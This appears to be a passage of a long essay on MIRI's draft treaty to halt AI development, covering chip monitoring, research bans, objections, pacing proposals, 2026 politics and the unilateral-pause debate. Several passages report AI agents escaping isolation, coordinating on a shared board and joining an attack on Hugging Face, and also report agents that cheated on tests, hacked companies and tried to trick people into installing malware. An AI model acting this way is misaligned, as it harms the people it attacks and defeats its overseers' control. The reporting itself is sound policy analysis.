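Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. Anyone with more would have to keep the chips in declared facilities, but could still own them and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters. They would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

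The drafters expect the search to take longer than the 120-day deadline allows. In their timetable, authorities would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but the smallest clusters would take two years.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

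Inspectors would also need to tell what the chips are doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (inference), so one method is to fit slow cables. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work. If these methods didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring hardware built into the chips could eventually replace much of this checking, but the drafters think it needs another two to five years of development.

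### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on FLOP weakens as algorithms improve. The drafters use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring below that level.

The fall may be much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft, estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall from models released between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the same drop would take 14 to 20 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the fall is severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but reports that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

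The drafters set the ban below the frontier partly to allow for this, since they imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years. One year later, a run of 10^24 FLOP can match one of 3 × 10^24 from when they wrote if the threefold rate held, or one of 6 × 10^25 if the sixtyfold rate held. The higher figure is well beyond the 10^25 that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. Negotiators who copied the number today might therefore set a far looser limit than the drafters intended.

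The draft's main solution is to stop algorithms from improving. Governments would prohibit or closely supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, allows training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or produces better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of illegal research. The Technical Body would also test new models and lower the limits if the models were more capable than expected.

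### Inspections, force and the way out

To check on people as well as machines, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. If there were credible evidence of a hidden site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

These inspections need the Council's consensus, however, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The drafters expect both countries to also rely on their own spies, and the Technical Body would have to give them everything it learned. But if American intelligence found a secret Chinese project and China denied it, the Council could not settle the matter. The United States could then only make threats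 of its own, much as in the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which Barnett and Scher rated as having a high risk of war.

Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. Members would have access to shared computing, and MIRI suggests that richer members help poorer ones with the costs. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Except in emergencies, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to explain itself publicly, stop once the threat was gone and take no territory, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft thus keeps the airstrike from Yudkowsky's TIME article but adds legal conditions. MIRI cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.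 It also cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and kept them despite sanctions.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The agreement itself would have no end date. The drafters suggest lifting the halt when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field, experts agree that the methods work, there are strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project can proceed with care. These conditions are more than Bourgon offered in 2024, but nobody could apply them as a test. Researchers would also have to build up that record on models no stronger than the halt allows, and MIRI itself argues that success with weak models is little evidence about strong ones.

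### Objections

Secret clusters are the most obvious worry. Scher, writing for MIRI, guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s' worth of chips would escape monitoring. On the assumptions used above, 10,000 H100s in one place would reach the 10^24 limit in 1.2 days and could perform about 300 times that much computation in a year. Scher argues that monitoring will find more of the chips over time and that the rest will wear out. The drafters also think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre of that size. The danger is therefore greatest if a government hides a large cluster early or spreads it over many small sites.

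A reader asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up unwanted chips and hiring defectors. Scher answered that there would still be a strong legal market for chips, because people could keep running today's models on them, and that few people know how to build frontier AI.

Research is harder to police than hardware. Scher cites early findings that about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI needed less computing power than 16 H100s, so chip controls alone would block only around a third. He puts more hope in the small number of researchers who matter, and his gut estimate is that without the top 500, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. That may still be too fast. If the compute needed for a given ability now falls sixtyfold a year, at a third of that pace it would fall almost fourfold a year, which is faster than the drafters planned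 for. Scher also admits that the team has no working definition of the research it wants to restrict, and that verification would get harder once AIs could do the research themselves. He wrote in November 2025 that they were not yet good enough to drive progress. They now do a growing share of the work at the leading companies, so watching 500 people would cover less of the problem than it would have then.

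The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, also sees algorithms as a weak point. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), he supports "building the brakes", his phrase for something close to MIRI's off switch. He tells people who accept that survival might require a slowdown but still oppose one that, in such a case, their plan is to die. But he distinguishes stopping AI, which he calls red-lighting, from approving further steps once they are safe, or green-lighting. An international body that approves new systems may have to see the algorithms behind them, and countries may not want to share those. MIRI leaves most of this for later. Carlsmith replies that if the halt can't hold for long, the question of how to proceed will soon become urgent.

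He also worries that international restraint would concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. The comparison is fair only if those people could control it, which MIRI doubts. The draft does concentrate power, since the United States and China could amend the agreement without any other member's consent. Barnett and Scher had earlier given a halt a middling score on lock-in.

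The drafters accept that the world would lose some benefits of more capable AI, that companies and markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead. They limit the losses by letting people keep existing models and develop narrow ones, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the losses that remain. If the halt came later, people would give up less because they would have better models to keep, but waiting would be less safe. Once somebody has trained a model that can do serious harm, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

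The draft assumes that governments want a halt, and the drafters concede that none do yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers that many policies lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly provides it. It proposes that the two powers first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about their systems, then test verification together, and only afterwards sign limits. Scher argues that leaders who believed even a fraction of what MIRI believes would accept whatever inspections were necessary. That may be true of leaders who feared extinction as much as he does, but those who were merely worried might sign the agreement and still refuse to let foreign auditors into their laboratories, and the draft is much weaker without those auditors.

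### Pacing as an alternative

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants governments to control when more capable AI arrives, without necessarily stopping it. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes doing this internationally, with countries coordinating before they regulate much at home. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues considered starting with the United States alone. They had spent most of a week on the ideas and called them tentative.

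They would begin, if necessary, with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. After that, the government could make companies spend, say, at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety work that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Or it could bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time, perhaps nine months, after its training ended. Their ideal is a limit on risk itself, judged by independent assessors, for example less than 1 percent existential risk a month. That limit would allow up to about 11 percent over a year, more than the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

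Pacing would be far easier to enforce than MIRI's halt. Auditors would work inside a few known companies, and nobody would have to search universities for 16-chip clusters or ban a field of research. Lifland and colleagues also think pacing would slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal less from a slower rival. MIRI's drafters, by contrast, expected a halt by the United States alone to gain only those six months.

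The deeper disagreement is over whether a model's risk can be measured. Under pacing, companies would keep building stronger models whenever the assessors thought it safe, and could use those models for safety research. MIRI thinks nobody can tell in advance which model will be the dangerous one, so it set its limits far below the frontier. Lifland and colleagues admit that risk assessments are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or botch them.

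## Public and political response in 2026, and the dispute over how to slow AI

The new strategy changed what MIRI spent money on more than it changed the total. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it budgeted around $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (which now included most of its governance work) and the rest for operations. It still paid for a little alignment research.

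Large donations in 2020 and 2021 had allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million and, given its spending that year, can't have started the year with much more than $17 million. The $6 million it asked for that winter would have restored its reserves to two years' expenses. MIRI's summer 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, reported "generous donations" that would pay for "bigger, bolder plans".

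A reader of the fundraising appeal asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and why a donor who compares charities by results should choose it. An employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI tries unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who want a specific product should give less to MIRI. The employee called the book a "slam dunk" and said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI also wrote that it needed to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked, so it probably had little evidence about this when politics began to change in 2026.

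### MIRI's campaigns in 2026

MIRI drew more attention from politicians than it had before. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing in January. MIRI (2026) reported in its newsletter that by March Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. On 30 April Sanders hosted an online forum on the "existential threat" of AI and called for international cooperation like that on nuclear weapons. He also said there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate.

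MIRI started a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which also covers jobs, privacy and robots. Its staff hope that readers who come for those subjects will be more willing to hear about extinction. They published an opinion piece in The Hill calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and gave interviews to outlets from Fox News to the left-wing British site Novara Media. In 2024 Duleba had planned to leave protests to other groups, but in March 2026 several staff members planned to join a march in San Francisco where Soares was to speak.

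That autumn Aaron Scher wrote a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. He wrote that MIRI had warned of extinction for more than two decades, but that people in policy had learned of the danger only recently. MIRI's goal remained as strict as before. Its staff say on its website that "the only reasonable response" is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment.

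In November MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign called "Do Not Accept", with a short film for cinemas and plans for outdoor advertising in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents its case as seven terms and conditions that AI companies have supposedly accepted on everyone's behalf. The first is that their AIs are "already escaping our control". As evidence, the campaign cites a Reuters report on an OpenAI test that summer. About 1,200 agents, meant to be sealed off from one another and from the internet, set up a message board, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

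The film contains much less argument. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user rcc complained that it never explains what superintelligence is or why it would threaten anyone. rcc wrote that viewers already think extinction is bad, so an emotional appeal has to connect extinction to AI, and the film leaves that to the website. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, answered that people already distrust AI companies, know the idea from films like *The Terminator*, and often respond better if the arguments come after the emotion. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, thought any advertising was better than none, because an absence of ads suggests that few people care. The campaign was too new for either side to have figures, but rcc's objection would be easy to test by asking people who have seen only the film what it was about.

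### How far companies and governments moved

In 2026, nobody with power over frontier AI agreed to the enforced, worldwide and open-ended halt that MIRI wants, though several came closer to doing so than before.

In June Anthropic supported having an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI. This resembles the off switch Bourgon proposed in 2024, and MIRI responded by urging its readers to contact their representatives. But Anthropic did not promise to use the option, and had only a temporary pause in mind. MIRI's campaigners point out on the *Do not accept* site that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development it could not make safe, then dropped that promise in 2026 because it made no sense if rivals kept racing.

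More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies then signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In its newsletter of 1 August, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described them as asking for "a slowdown option". Their support carries some weight because they do the work that a halt would stop, but they can't commit their employers or foreign competitors to anything. Companies would also still be on course to build superintelligence under a slowdown, only later.

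Jacob Coxon went further than the signatories by resigning from Anthropic. MIRI put the resignation first among the events that had started what it called a global conversation about AI. Anthropic carried on after Coxon left.

In September the heads of the companies publicly supported slowing down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes voluntary commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the companies under competition law on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety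 talks.

On 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He argued that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replied that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

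In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed any centralised control of AI by international bodies. MIRI's draft agreement would create such a body, though the United States would have a veto. Washington might find a deal made directly with China easier to accept, and the two governments did at least start talking.

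Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024, during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). A US official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* said the aims were to agree on best practices and keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The official did not want to "stifle innovation" and stressed that everything the companies had done was voluntary. Before the next summit, the former US diplomat Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that there were few details, trust was low, and earlier talks had turned into sessions for airing grievances.

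The September summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). An incident channel could one day help to verify a halt, and MIRI's own suggested sequence begins with small steps like this. But neither government accepted any limit on training, chips or research, so both can go on building more capable models.

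The American public was less divided than its leaders. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64 percent of US adults held this view, including majorities in both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. People can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or their children's schoolwork, and this does not mean they support a treaty. But the poll suggests that voters would be willing to listen to a politician who proposed a slowdown, which Duleba's strategy had depended on.

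### How much of this MIRI can take credit for

MIRI's book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its authors' interviews drew millions of views, though the book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI wrote that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. That may overstate the book's influence, since politicians are often polite to authors and MIRI was trying to raise money.

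MIRI's influence is easiest to trace in the case of Sanders, who met Yudkowsky and Soares before he held a forum on their subject. But other researchers also took part in the briefing, and Sanders may have invited them because he was already worried. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson declared his support for a treaty banning superintelligence at the end of a debate in which Soares was one of six panellists, but he too may have arrived with that view. Others have also drawn on MIRI's draft agreement, which Lifland names as one of two examples of the international deal he thinks the US should seek.

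Most of the political movement has plausible causes other than MIRI's work. On 3 September the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called recent behaviour by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) opens its case with agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. MIRI's own account of how the global conversation began also lists these incidents, along with Coxon's resignation and the calls from company leaders and employees.

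The incidents can't explain everything, because Anthropic endorsed the option of a pause in June, before OpenAI began to admit at the end of July what its agents had done. But by June, Anthropic had discovered how well Mythos could hack. More capable models may also have pushed the US and China to talk. The official's concern about non-state actors fits that explanation better than it fits MIRI's, since MIRI argues that a superintelligence would be deadly in anyone's hands.

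Other groups also made the argument. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, as its *Superintelligent AI* shows, and the Future of Life Institute has its own large audience. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days. Two MIRI staff members appear in it, but MIRI did not help make it.

MIRI could still have had an influence that these comparisons would miss. When the agents escaped, journalists and legislators could use an explanation that MIRI had spent years spreading. Without it, they might have treated the events as ordinary security failures. Bourgon's 2024 plan was partly to prepare for such a moment. Checking whether it worked would require knowing what those journalists and legislators had read beforehand, or comparing places that MIRI's message had reached with places it had not. Without that evidence, it is reasonable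 to credit MIRI with a detailed proposal and some influential listeners, but not with the wider change of mood.

### Whether to stop without waiting for others

As slowing AI became easier to imagine, people who feared superintelligence began to argue about how to do it. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had recommended the MIRI book, attacked one approach, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in a post called *Against SURA*. According to his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA hold that a company worried about alignment must stop regardless of what its rivals do, that its worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Alexander adds that they have no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

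Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. The world would then have to rely on Plan C, in which the companies that care most about alignment stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. If the careful people have all resigned, or the careful companies have closed, careless companies will build superintelligence instead. He therefore thinks SURA undermines Plan C in order to pursue Plan A, and he doubts it even helps Plan A.

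The argument depends heavily on the chance of surviving without a global pause. Call that chance *c*, and let *a* be the chance of a pause. If a pause guaranteed survival, the total chance of survival would be *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Suppose that pressure for unilateral stops raised *a* from 10 to 12 percent. Someone who puts *c* at 50 percent should oppose the pressure if it lowers *c* by more than about 1.1 points. For someone who puts *c* at 5 percent, the threshold is about 2.2 points, which is over two-fifths of *c*. These figures are invented, but they show why people who share MIRI's pessimism find Alexander's warning less worrying than he does.

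Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, accepts that a large share of humanity's chances may lie in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C too, and thinks people raise awareness when they resign from the big companies and explain why. He puts the burden of proof on those who stay, because he thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

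In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) argues that Alexander chose the weakest version of a pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves people to alignment and products without firing them, and invites other companies and countries to help improve the definition. If nobody follows, it resumes training. A company could therefore try such a pause without giving up Plan C for good.

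A company could instead promise to pause only if its rivals did. Irving argues that this may be harder than pausing first, though it sounds easier because it requires nothing of the company at first. Executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies seldom do. His own plan has some of the same problem, because the company that paused would later have to judge whether the others had followed. But it would have stopped in the meantime, and rivals could respond to an actual pause instead of a promise.

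MIRI does not fit Alexander's description of SURA very well. It wants governments to stop everyone, and its draft agreement treats a stop by the United States alone as unlikely to achieve much. The protest that MIRI staff planned to join in March asked company heads to commit to pausing if every other major laboratory did the same, the sort of conditional promise that Irving thinks companies will struggle to keep. MIRI's plan for those who refuse to stop ranges from chip controls to military force. Unlike Alexander, MIRI sees almost no hope in Plan C, so it has little reason to protect that plan.

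Lifland takes a position between them, proposing that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the US could manage without losing. His plan is close to Irving's, but it applies to a country rather than a company.

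Others objected to Plan C itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it amounts to the same thing as a crude national race for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad side can. Alexander replied, as quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause agreed among the companies most concerned with alignment. The remaining disagreement, about what a worried company should do once both have failed, is narrower than the post's title suggests.

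### Whether MIRI's message undercuts alignment research

Seth Herd had raised a different worry in response to MIRI's 2024 communications strategy. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, he argued that MIRI and the more hopeful researchers undercut each other's messages. MIRI has to tell the public that alignment will almost certainly fail if development continues, while people working on alignment have to say that it might succeed. Outsiders see experts calling one another wrong, conclude that nobody understands the problem, and ignore them all. Herd tentatively suggested that everyone might agree to work hard on alignment while slowing AI as much as possible.

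One of his readers pointed out that the two messages conflict less than he feared. A person can think doom is fairly unlikely and still want governments to end the race, or think it is likely but expect governments to make things worse. Public support for slowing down also seems to have grown in 2026 while experts continued to disagree. The conflict is sharper over money and careers, because donors and young researchers have little reason to choose alignment work if they believe MIRI.

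Herd found a point on which the camps could agree, that a rushed attempt at alignment could fail even if alignment is fairly easy. He thinks much of MIRI's pessimism comes from its low opinion of people and institutions, which he shares. A team that could in principle build a safe aircraft on its first try might still fall into rivalry, cut corners under competition and discover its mistakes too late. Campaigners could argue for more time on those grounds without telling alignment researchers that their work is hopeless. In late November 2026 Herd and another LessWrong user published *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, an exchange of statements that they had revised in private until neither wanted to change anything more. They wrote that their positions had by then "converged a lot".
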